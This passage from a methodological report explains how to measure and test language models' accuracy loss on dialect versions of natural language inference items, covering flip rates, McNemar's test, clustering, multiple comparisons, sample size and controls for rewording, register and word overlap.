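Let *S* be a model's accuracy on the standard items, *D* its accuracy on the dialect versions, and *R* the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 33.3% when the three labels are equally common.

Gap = *S* − *D*

Relative drop = (*S* − *D*) / *S*

Share of above-chance accuracy lost = (*S* − *D*) / (*S* − *R*)

The fourth measure requires the model's answer to each item. It counts harmful flips (right in the standard version, wrong in dialect) and their opposite, helpful flips. If *n* items include *b* harmful flips and *c* helpful ones, then

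Harmful-flip rate = *b* / *n*

Helpful-flip rate = *c* / *n*

The gap is the rate of harmful flips minus the rate of helpful flips, (*b* − *c*) / *n*. A four-point gap could come from 4% harmful flips and no helpful ones, or from 14% harmful and 10% helpful.

Here are the first three measures for some of the Basque and Vietnamese results:

| Model and test | Standard → dialect | Gap | Relative drop | Above-chance accuracy lost |
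|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, Basque | 75.63 → 71.77 | 3.9 | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Basque | 38.81 → 33.78 | 5.0 | 13% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, Southern Vietnamese | 74 → 69 | 5.0 | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Vietnamese | 33 → 33 | 0 | 0% | Not meaningful |

The gaps for XLM-RoBERTa and Llama differ by only about one point, but XLM-RoBERTa kept most of its ability, while Llama lost nearly all of its own.

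The relative drop understates such losses because it includes the third of the items that a model could get right by guessing. If XLM-RoBERTa fell from 75.63% to 33.3%, it would do no better than guessing, but its relative drop would be only 56%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, a study of artificial dialects, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) avoid this problem by measuring how much of a model's above-chance accuracy is lost. They count a fall to 33.33% on XNLI as a complete loss.

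This measure becomes unreliable when a model starts close to chance, because it divides by the model's small margin over chance. If Llama had scored two points higher on dialect, its loss would have been 55% instead of 92%. The same two points would have changed XLM-RoBERTa's loss from 9% to 4%. Llama's figure also compares 621 standard items with 894 rewritten ones, since Bengoetxea and colleagues gave no score for that prompt on the fully matched set. It is safer to say only that Llama lost most of its small advantage over guessing.

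If some labels are more common than others, researchers should also report the share of the most common label, since a model can reach that accuracy by always choosing it.

### Weak models and invalid answers

Tran and colleagues warn that a small gap can reflect low performance on both versions, because a model that cannot do the task has no real accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5 0.5B is an extreme example, scoring 33% on every Vietnamese version. If it always gave the same label, none of its predictions flipped between versions either.

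A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good at inference, and a high one doesn't prove that dialect is the problem. A model that guesses separately on each version, among three labels, gets the standard item right and the dialect item wrong 22% of the time (1/3 × 2/3). It makes the opposite, helpful flip equally often, so the accuracy gap is zero on average. Flip rates should therefore be reported with the accuracies.

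Researchers usually mark answers outside the permitted labels as wrong, so a drop in accuracy can reflect more invalid answers, more incorrect labels, or both. Suppose a model gives a valid label for 90% of the standard items and 80% of the dialect items, and 70% of its valid labels are correct in both cases. Its accuracy falls from 63% on the standard items to 56% on the dialect items, entirely because it gives more invalid answers.

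The effect can also go the other way. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.05% on standard Basque and 14.33% on dialect. If it was guessing whenever it gave a valid label, about 21% of its answers would have been valid on the standard items and 43% on the dialect items. It would then have followed the instructions more often in dialect without understanding the dialect any better.

Invalid answers matter to users, so researchers shouldn't simply remove them. Reporting the share of valid answers on each version, the accuracy with invalid answers counted as wrong, and the accuracy on items where both answers were valid is more informative. The items with two valid answers may be easier than the rest, so the last figure may overstate accuracy. Comparing the probabilities of the three labels, as Heredia and colleagues did for Basque, avoids invalid answers because one label always has the highest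 probability.

### Why matched items need a paired test

A significance test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the *p*-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below .05.

The ordinary test for comparing two percentages assumes that they come from separate groups. The two halves of a matched test set are linked, because an item that is hard in standard language is usually hard in dialect too. *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, gives a similar example from medicine, in which doctors recorded the walking distance of 156 patients before and after surgery. The ordinary test does not apply there because both percentages describe the same people.

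Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two models on the same items. It works equally well for one model on two versions of the items. Researchers sort the items into four groups:

| | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version right** | *a* | *b* (harmful flips) |
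| **Standard version wrong** | *c* (helpful flips) | *d* |

The test uses only *b* and *c*. If dialect makes no difference to accuracy, a flip is as likely to be helpful as harmful, like the two sides of a coin. The statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 gives *p* < .05, and a value above 10.83 gives *p* < .001.

XLM-RoBERTa's Basque gap can serve as an example. The model got about 470 of the 621 standard items right and 446 of the dialect ones, a net loss of 24. The published totals don't show how many answers changed, so suppose that 62 flips were harmful and 38 helpful:

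| | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard version right** | 408 | 62 | 470 |
| **Standard version wrong** | 38 | 113 | 151 |
| **Total** | 446 | 175 | 621 |

McNemar's statistic is 24² / 100 = 5.76, which gives *p* = .016. The harmful-flip rate is 10.0% and the helpful-flip rate is 6.1%, a gap of 3.9 points.

Statistical significance depends on how many answers changed as well as on the net loss, because a given net loss is more likely to arise by chance when many answers change in both directions. If 24 more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, *p* is below .05 when fewer than 150 answers changed in total, and below .001 only when at most 52 did.

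A confidence interval shows how precise the gap is. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of items to another, is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

In the example, the standard error is 1.6 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.0 points. The loss is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

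Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using a 5% significance level. The plain version above had a false positive rate above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but the rate never exceeded 5.37%. The exact version, which calculates coin-toss probabilities directly, and the version with a "continuity correction" were too cautious and missed more real differences.

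Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-*p* version of McNemar's test, which takes the exact *p*-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split between harmful and helpful flips. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. The choice of version matters most for small test sets. If a model has five harmful flips and no helpful ones, the plain version gives *p* = .025, mid-*p* gives .031 and the exact version gives .063.

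### The significance tests for XNLIvar

Bengoetxea and colleagues tested the gaps in XNLIvar with a chi-square test of independence, using the versions with one rewrite per item. They reported *p* < .001 for the encoder and the prompted models in both languages. Checking this fully would require the models' individual answers, but we can work out from the net losses alone what McNemar's test could have found.

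| Language and model | Net loss, of 621 items | *p* < .05 requires | *p* < .001 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, Gemma 2 27B | 49 | Any number of changed answers | At most 221 changed answers |
| Basque, XLM-RoBERTa | 24 | At most 148 | At most 52 |
| Spanish, XLM-RoBERTa | 10 | At most 26 | Impossible |
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is the clearest problem. Llama answered 480 of 621 items correctly in standard Spanish (77.29%) and 479 in the rewritten versions (77.13%). A difference of one item in 621 cannot be significant under any valid test. McNemar's test would give *p* = .32 if only one answer had changed, and a higher value if more had. Llama's gap was larger on the full set of 666 rewrites, at 1.77 points, but an ordinary unpaired test of that gap gives a *p*-value of about .45.

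The researchers most likely applied the test of independence to paired answers, in a table like the one above, though this can't be confirmed because the paper doesn't include the tables behind its tests. Used this way, the test measures whether getting the standard version right is associated with getting the dialect version right. The two are almost always associated, because easy items tend to stay easy in dialect.

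Three tests of the constructed Basque example give very different results:

| Test | Question it answers | χ² | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Are harmful flips more common than helpful ones? | 5.76 | .016 |
| Chi-square test of the two totals | Would the accuracies differ if they came from separate sets of items? | 2.40 | .12 |
| Chi-square test of independence on paired answers | Do the same items tend to be right in both versions? | 215 | < .001 |

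In the example, the model gets 87% of the dialect items right when it got the standard version right, and 25% when it got the standard version wrong. This association produces the large value in the last row, which would be about as large if the gap were zero. If dialect turned all of the model's answers into random guesses, the association would disappear and the result would probably not be significant, which is the opposite of what a researcher wants.

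The Basque losses may still be real. Gemma's loss is significant by McNemar's test no matter how its answers changed, at least before accounting for items that share a premise. XLM-RoBERTa's loss is probably significant at the .05 level, since it would fall short only if at least 150 answers, nearly a quarter of the test, had changed.

It is harder to judge whether XLM-RoBERTa could reach *p* < .001. In the Central Vietnamese varieties, the harmful-flip rate of 6.5% and the average gap of 3.9 points imply that roughly 9% of answers changed between right and wrong. If the same share of the 621 items changed, that would be about 57 items, slightly over the limit of 52. This comparison is rough because it involves different models and tasks.

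The Spanish losses are much less certain. XLM-RoBERTa's loss of ten items is significant only if at most 26 answers changed, and Llama's loss is indistinguishable from zero.

### Items that share a premise

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but items with the same premise are not. If a speaker's rewrite makes a premise hard to understand, the model may fail on all three items that use it. The 621 Basque items may therefore contain less information than 621 unrelated items would.

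An adjusted McNemar's test by Durkalski and colleagues allows for such groups. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers to several questions with those of their relatives, gives the formula. When every premise has the same number of items, it simplifies to

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / Σ(*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ)²

Here *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ are the harmful and helpful flips for premise *k*, and Σ means adding up the results for all premises. The numerator is the same as before. The denominator depends on how the flips are grouped:

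| Flips among a premise's three items | Added to the ordinary denominator | Added to the adjusted denominator |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Two harmful | 2 | 4 |
| Three harmful | 3 | 9 |
| One harmful, one helpful | 2 | 0 |

When harmful flips cluster in the same premises, the denominator grows and the evidence weakens. In the constructed example, adjusting the denominator from 100 to 160 would lower the statistic from 5.76 to 3.6 and raise *p* to .06.

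The last row shows that grouping can also strengthen the evidence. If an unclear premise makes a model answer "neutral" to all three hypotheses, the model may start getting the entailment item wrong and the neutral item right. These two flips cancel out within the premise, so they add no uncertainty to the total.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error on existing tests grows after allowing for grouping. It tripled on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and grew by 10% on RACE-H, which has about three. NLI sets have groups of similar size to those in RACE-H, but Miller's figures are for accuracy on one version of a test, and the effect on a gap between two versions could be different.

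Researchers can also allow for grouping by resampling, which needs no special formula:

1. For each item, subtract the dialect score from the standard score. The result is 1 for a harmful flip, −1 for a helpful flip and 0 for no change.
2. Draw premises at random until there are as many as in the original set, allowing repeats. Each premise brings all its items with it.
3. Average the differences to get a gap, and repeat the draw several thousand times.
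4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these gaps. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

The same method works when a premise has several dialect versions, as some do in XNLIvar. All versions of a premise stay together in the draw, and averaging their scores first prevents premises with many versions from counting more than others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of a question this way.

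Resampling premises shows how much the gap might vary with other sentences, but not with other writers. The 2026 Basque set has a single writer per dialect, so resampling its premises can't show whether a dialect's gap is particular to that writer. With a dozen writers, researchers could resample the writers too, although the confidence interval would be rough.

### Several dialects and models

Testing many combinations of models and dialects will produce some significant results by chance. Tran and colleagues tested ten models on six Vietnamese varieties, which makes 60 comparisons for NLI alone. At the 5% level, three would be significant on average even if dialect had no effect.

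Holm's correction reduces the risk of false positives from running several tests by setting a stricter limit. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with .05 divided by the number of tests. If it is at or below that limit, they compare the next one with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its limit.

With 60 tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below .00083 for any loss to be significant after correction. The largest Vietnamese NLI loss was Gemma 3 4B's, at ten items out of 100. Even if no answers had changed from wrong to right, McNemar's test would give *p* = .0016 for that loss, so none of the 60 losses can be significant after correction. Tran and colleagues report no significance tests, and their NLI results are more useful for their overall pattern than for any single model and variety.

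Researchers can test the overall pattern with a single test instead of 60 by averaging the change in each item's score over all models and varieties, then resampling the 100 items. To compare several dialect versions at once for a single model, they can use Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more versions. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of five models answering the same 100 orthodontics questions, uses Cochran's Q first and then McNemar's test with Holm's correction for each pair of models.

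The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that makes this correction and can also resample whole groups of items. Chandrahas used it to compare nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. The models' individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests. With paired tests, more of the gaps might have been significant.

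Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same 1,000 MultiNLI items. With one version of the prompt, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent models:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

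When nine models all lose accuracy on a dialect, their results therefore count as fewer than nine independent confirmations. The exact figure may not apply to accuracy gaps, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes much of the difficulty the models share. But a rewrite that changed an item's correct label would still affect all the capable models at once.

### Variation between runs and prompts

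A gap can also change when researchers repeat the experiment on the same items. For encoders, the main cause is training, which starts from partly random settings and uses the examples in random order. Heredia and colleagues trained each encoder three times. With training data translated into Basque, the standard deviation of accuracy on XNLIeu ranged from 0.06 points for XLM-RoBERTa to 0.71 for RoBERTa-EusCrawl.

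Bengoetxea and colleagues probably averaged three runs too. XLM-RoBERTa's score of 75.63% on 621 items corresponds to 469⅔ correct answers, which is impossible in a single run. McNemar's test requires answers that are either right or wrong, so it applies to one run at a time. Researchers can use all three runs by averaging each item's scores and then resampling premises. They should not treat three runs on 621 items as 1,863 items, because each run uses the same questions.

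Prompted models may give different answers each time because they choose words partly at random. A "temperature" setting controls this, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Tran and colleagues set the temperature to zero for GPT-4o and turned off random sampling for the other models. Miller advises against changing the temperature only to reduce noise, since this can alter the model's behaviour and its average score. Miller instead recommends using the probabilities the model assigns to the answers where possible, and otherwise asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

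*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much averaging can help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy typically need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing the answers lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4. The benefit is probably smaller for one-word NLI answers, which vary less than computer programs.

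Averaging repeated answers to one prompt does not remove the effect of the prompt's wording, which changed Llama 3.1 70B's Basque gap by up to 6.5 points. It is best to choose several prompts in advance, use each one on both versions, and report the average gap and the range.

Adding more items doesn't solve this problem either, because every item would use the same prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications where language models rated text. The corrected standard errors included variation from prompt wording and the choice of rating model. NLI has an answer key and needs no rating model, so only part of this added variation applies.

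### How many items does a test need?

A test set should be large enough to detect the smallest loss that matters. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real loss of that size in four out of five attempts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for McNemar's test:

Smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(*q* / *n*)

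Here *q* is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, in either direction. The number 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. To find the number of items needed for a given gap *g*, researchers can rearrange the formula:

*n* = 7.85 × *q* / *g*²

For a two-point gap (*g* = 0.02), the test needs about 2,000 items if 10% of the answers change and about 3,900 if 20% do. Detecting a one-point gap would require four times as many.

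Applied to existing test sets, the formula gives these smallest detectable gaps, in percentage points:

| Test set | Items | 10% of answers change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese NLI, one variety | 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| XNLIvar without repetitions | 621 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Basque test set from 2026 | About 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| SNLI or MultiNLI validation set | About 9,800 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

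These figures assume independent items. If shared premises made the standard error 10% larger, as in Miller's RACE-H example, the test would need 21% more items, or about 2,400 instead of 2,000. That is 800 premises with three hypotheses each.

The 2026 Basque set is therefore large enough to detect a two-point loss, but XNLIvar is not. If dialect lowered a model's true accuracy by two points and changed 10% of its answers, a test with 621 items would show a significant loss only about 35% of the time.

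A small gap can be convincing if the test set is large. ELECTRA-small lost only 1.1 points on SNLI when Aluguvelly replaced standard words with slang, but that is a net loss of about 108 of 9,842 items, which would be significant even if 31% of the answers had changed. XLM-RoBERTa's Spanish gap is larger, at 1.6 points, but much less certain because it amounts to only ten items.

Small test sets also tend to exaggerate the losses they detect, as Card and colleagues point out. On 621 items where 10% of the answers change, a gap has to reach about 2.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1.5 points, every significant loss will overstate it by at least a point. When researchers publish only significant results, readers will overestimate the effect of dialect.

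Dialect may still affect accuracy when the measured drop isn't statistically significant. Suppose 61 of Llama's Spanish answers changed, 31 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 2.6. To conclude that a model handles a dialect well, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept and check that the whole interval lies below it.

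### What to report

- The exact model and date, every prompt, and the number of training runs
- The number of items, premises and writers, and the share of each label
- Accuracy on both versions, with the accuracy expected from guessing
- The gap with its 95% confidence interval, and the share of above-chance accuracy lost
- The numbers of harmful and helpful flips
- The share of valid answers on each version
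- A paired test that allows for shared premises, corrected for all comparisons made
- The range of gaps across runs and prompts
- The model's answer to every item, so that others can repeat the analysis

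## How can the effect of dialect be separated from other changes in the text?

A gap in accuracy between standard and dialect items shows that a model does worse on the rewritten text, but not that dialect is the reason, because rewriting a sentence usually changes several things at once. To find out which change causes the errors, researchers need controls, such as versions of the same items that contain one of the other changes but no dialect.

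| Possible cause of a gap | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of wording | Reword the items in standard language |
| Informal register | Rewrite the items in informal standard language |
| Random errors | Misspell the standard items about as heavily as the dialect changes them |
| Changed length | Lengthen or shorten the standard items by the same amount |
| Changed word overlap between premise and hypothesis | Reword the standard items so that their overlap changes by the same amount |
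| Mixed varieties within a pair | Test all four combinations of standard and dialect sentences |
| Harder source sentences | Use the same items for every dialect, each with a standard counterpart |
| Translation | Start from text that people wrote in the language itself |
| Changed meaning | Have dialect speakers label the rewritten items afresh |

### Rewording without dialect

Models often change their answers when someone rewords a sentence, even if both versions are in standard English. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured this with six models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, including RoBERTa-large and three sizes of DeBERTa. Flan-T5, a language model, wrote five paraphrases of each hypothesis. The changes were small, such as "Sweat built up upon his face" becoming "The sweat had built up on his face".

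The researchers kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model under test judged that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Using only items that the model had originally answered correctly, they replaced the hypothesis with each paraphrase in turn. At least one of the five paraphrases changed the answer on 12.92% of these items in MultiNLI and 16.54% in SNLI. Excluding changes from entailment or contradiction to neutral, which are milder errors, the rates were 6.58% and 10.24%.

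A dialect effect has to exceed this baseline for ordinary rewording. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the baseline counts an item as an error if any of its five paraphrases fails, while a dialect item usually has only one altered version. On MultiNLI, 12.92% of items failed on at least one paraphrase. The average error rate for a single paraphrase is therefore between 2.6% (12.92% / 5), if only one paraphrase failed for each of these items, and 12.9%, if all five did. When Ziems and colleagues changed one dialect feature at a time in MultiNLI hypotheses, 2.9% to 6.9% of the answers went from right to wrong, depending on the feature. These rates are within the range for ordinary rewording, although most of the dialect changes were lighter than a full paraphrase.

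The 12.92% performance degradation that Arakelyan and colleagues report differs from a loss of accuracy because they started from correct answers and so could count only changes from right to wrong. A measure of accuracy would also count paraphrases that turned a wrong answer into a right one, which would offset some of those losses.

Some of the flips may also have occurred because paraphrases changed the meaning. Two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 paraphrases equivalent to the originals, but with five paraphrases per item, an error rate of 1% could still affect up to 5% of the items. The filter probably lowered the flip rate, since it removed paraphrases that the model failed to recognise as equivalent.

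Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, give a measure for single paraphrases. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 problems in two variants of NLI. In one, defeasible NLI, the model decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a woman has just thrown a bowling ball, the fact that it "falls in the gutter first" makes a strike less likely.

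Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

Consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

Two models with 80% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. A model that gets every paraphrase right for 80% of problems and every paraphrase wrong for the other 20% has a consistency of 1. A model that gets 80% of the paraphrases of each problem right has a consistency of 0.68.

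On defeasible problems based on SNLI, RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%. It therefore got one of two paraphrases right and the other wrong 9.9% of the time, or about 5% harmful flips and 5% helpful ones. By the same formula, wording accounted for about 38% of the variance in whether RoBERTa was right (0.0495 / 0.130). A dialect test with the same flip rates would show no effect beyond that of rewording in standard English.

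Srikanth and colleagues also found that RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people, who changed more of the words and strayed further from the original meaning. If people write the dialect version, people should also write the standard paraphrases used as a control, because machine paraphrases may change the text too little, which would make the dialect effect look larger than it is.

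The writers would need stricter instructions than in that study, which allowed paraphrases to add small details. For example, one acceptable paraphrase of "The man got a discount" was that he saved 10% with a coupon. In ordinary NLI, a premise could entail that the man got a discount without establishing the percentage, so the added detail would change the label from entailment to neutral.

The Northern version of the Vietnamese items is the closest thing to a rewording control among the dialect tests of NLI, and no model lost accuracy on it. But the Northern rewrites may have changed fewer words than the others did, so they probably control only for light rewording.

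### Random errors and register

Typing errors also make a text unfamiliar to a model, so if it loses as much accuracy on misspelt standard text as on dialect, the cause may be unfamiliar text in general rather than dialect. Lin and colleagues tested this on reasoning problems, not on NLI. They replaced, deleted and added characters and words in the standard English problems until the text was less predictable than the African American English version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average perplexity was 9.4 on the original standard problems and 17.5 on the dialect ones.

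Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still did worse on the dialect than on damaged standard text of similar perplexity. They report this only for these two models, the largest of the three they tested, and conclude that difficulty in processing the text does not fully explain the lower scores.

Changes in meaning could explain part of the rest. Lin and colleagues give an example in which "encode the answer" was rephrased by speakers as "wrap it up". The new instruction is less specific, so a model could interpret the dialect correctly and still fail to encode the answer.

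Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, combine several controls in one experiment. They test whether email assistants still answer questions and carry out tasks correctly when users word their requests differently, so this isn't a test of NLI either. A language model rewrote the requests in different styles, and Multi-VALUE produced versions in four dialects. Another model checked that each style version still made the same request.

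The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's results on 400 questions about emails (EnronQA), 50 conversations that require actions (ToolTalk) and 90 office tasks (WorkBench). The first row gives the scores on the original requests, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Four plain rewordings, range | −0.5 to +0.3 | −9.0 to +1.3 | −2.6 to +4.1 |
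| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Padded with chatter | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Grammatical slips | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Four dialects, average | −3.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Plain rewordings provide a baseline for measuring the effect of dialect. On EnronQA, they changed accuracy by half a point at most, while each of the four dialects lowered it by at least 2.6 points. On ToolTalk, one plain rewording lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, and only Indian English lowered it more, by 14.7 points. On WorkBench, only Singapore English, which lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, had a larger effect than every plain rewording. The evidence for a dialect effect beyond rewording is therefore fairly good on EnronQA and much weaker on the other two tests.

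Chen and colleagues also compare dialect with grammatical slips and suggest that isolated slips cannot account for the whole dialect effect. On EnronQA, dialect lowered scores more than the slips did on average, but the difference of 1.2 points is only about five questions. On ToolTalk and WorkBench, the slips lowered scores more than the average dialect did.

The slips are also an imperfect control. Chen and colleagues did not match the number of slips to the number of dialect changes, and their program added every dialect feature it could, which they call a deliberate worst case. The slips also include dropped articles, missing plural endings and objects moved to the front of the sentence. Multi-VALUE uses similar changes to produce Indian or Singapore English, so some of the same forms appear in both the slips and the dialects. Random misspellings make a better control because they don't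 belong to any dialect.

The register results show that informal language is not always harder for models. On both tests that required actions, formal wording lowered scores far more than casual wording did. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the model took no action from 0.4% to 12.2%. NLI does not involve taking actions, so this kind of loss may not occur there.

Added length can also lower accuracy. Padding the EnronQA questions lowered it by 26 points when the assistant searched the emails by keyword, but by only 3 points with a better search method. Most of the 26-point loss came from the search, a step that NLI doesn't have. An NLI study therefore needs its own length control, unless the rewrites are about as long as the originals, as they were in Vietnamese.

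### One grammar rule at a time

Another way to isolate a cause is to change only one feature. In multiple-choice tests that do not include NLI, Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to apply a single grammar rule to every question where it fitted. They then used McNemar's test to compare the answers with those to the standard versions. Replacing *there* with *it*, as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the 1,629 questions the change affected. Leaving out plural endings lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the drop was still statistically significant because the rule affected 16,804 questions.

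The losses from individual dialect rules don't necessarily add up to the loss from the whole dialect. Pan and colleagues took 4,452 questions that three Singapore English rules could each change. The rules drop prepositions, drop *is* or *are* before a noun phrase, and put *one* after a relative clause instead of *who* or *that* before it.

| Rules applied together | Sum of the separate losses | Measured loss |
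|---|---|---|
| Prepositions and *is/are* | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| Prepositions and *one* | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| All three | 1.21 | 2.00 |

Together, the three rules reduce accuracy by about two thirds more than the sum of their separate losses, possibly because a reader can often work out one missing word from the rest of the sentence, but this gets harder as more words disappear. A researcher who tests each feature separately and adds up the losses may therefore underestimate the effect of a dialect.

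These experiments show which grammatical changes matter, but they have no control for rewording in general. This is a particular problem where Pan and colleagues count only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, as they do when they attribute at least 45% of the loss to a single rule. On MMLU, Gemma 2B scored 0.8 points higher overall on the Appalachian English questions than on the standard English ones, but it lost 13.2 points on the questions it had first answered correctly. Its standard English score was only 34.1% with four options per question, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and almost any change to the question could have made them wrong.

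In the nearest equivalent for NLI, Ziems and colleagues changed one dialect feature at a time in the hypothesis. If each item were also tested with a standard English rewording of similar size, the comparison would show how many of the errors come from the dialect feature itself.

### Word overlap

Models tend to answer entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, so a rewrite that changes the number of shared words can cause errors by itself. Bengoetxea and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance between each premise and its hypothesis in XNLIvar, and found that it was similar in the standard and dialect versions. Accuracy was still lower on dialect, so they conclude that linguistic variation is a more likely cause of the loss than a change in word overlap.

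But Levenshtein distance counts characters, so it is a crude measure of shared words:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Edit distance | Hypothesis words also in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is working late | She is working | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| She is workin late | She is working | 5 | 2 of 3 |

Dropping the *g* removes one of the three shared words and leaves the distance unchanged. This probably happened often in XNLIvar if the speakers rewrote only the premises, as the item counts suggest.

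Similar averages can also hide changes in individual items. Lower overlap can make a model miss an entailment, and higher overlap can make it predict one that isn't there. If overlap fell in half the items and rose by the same amount in the other half, the average would stay the same, but the model could make new errors in both halves.

There is good reason to suspect word overlap, because XLM-RoBERTa, the best encoder in XNLIvar, is known to be sensitive to it. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) ran the model on English stress tests, each of which targets one weakness of NLI models. Its accuracy was about 90% on ordinary English items, 85.3% on items with spelling errors and 67.3% on the word-overlap test.

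After training on a Finnish machine translation of MultiNLI, the model scored 77.8% on the overlap test and still scored 85.3% on the spelling test. Artetxe and colleagues explain that translating a premise and hypothesis separately often produces different words for the same thing, so a model trained on such pairs learns to rely less on matching words.

A better test for XNLIvar would count the shared words in each item and separate out the items where the count did not change. If accuracy fell as much on those items as on the rest, overlap could not explain much of the loss. If most of the new errors were entailments that the model now called neutral, and they occurred where overlap had fallen, overlap would be the likely cause. The data are public, so researchers could run this test by rerunning the encoder. Even if they ruled out overlap, the informal register and the rewording could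 still be causes.

### Different sentences and translated sentences

When Bengoetxea and colleagues removed the repeated sentences from XNLIvar, the Basque gaps widened. Removing only the repeated Western versions left XLM-RoBERTa at 73.14%, and removing only the Central ones left it at 72.70%, a difference of about four items out of 834. These tests change which sentences the set contains, but they don't separate dialect from informality or rewording, since all the remaining rewrites can still contain both.

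The Spanish results show how much the choice of sentences can matter. With translate-train, XLM-RoBERTa scored 84.67% on the items from Ecuador, 61.54% on those from Tenerife and 74.61% on the full standard set. Rewriting sentences in Ecuadorian Spanish is unlikely to have made them ten points easier, so the Ecuadorian speaker probably started with easier sentences, and the Tenerife speaker may have started with harder ones. Accuracy on the standard versions of each speaker's sentences would show how much of the 23-point difference existed before anyone rewrote them.

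Translation can also produce a loss that looks like a dialect effect. Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 NLI items in Spanish and had them translated into English. XLM-RoBERTa, trained on English, scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals, 77.5% on a professional translation and 78.5% on a machine translation. This loss of up to 3.5 points is nearly as large as the model's Basque dialect gap, even though the translations were in the language of its training data.

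A test set translated from English into a dialect could therefore show a gap of several points that dialect did not cause. The Spanish part of XNLIvar has a different problem, since its standard and rewritten versions both come from a machine translation from Basque. This affects the gap only if the speakers also fixed awkward phrases as they rewrote the text, because the better phrasing would then hide some of the loss from dialect.

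### A complete experiment

No published dialect test of NLI combines these controls, but one experiment could cover most of them. Researchers would start with standard items that native speakers wrote from scratch and make four more versions of each. Here is a constructed example for the English of the southern United States, where *fixing to* means "about to" and *done* marks a completed action. The correct label is contradiction in every row.

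| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The children are about to leave for school. | They have already left. |
| Standard paraphrase | The children will be leaving for school shortly. | They have gone already. |
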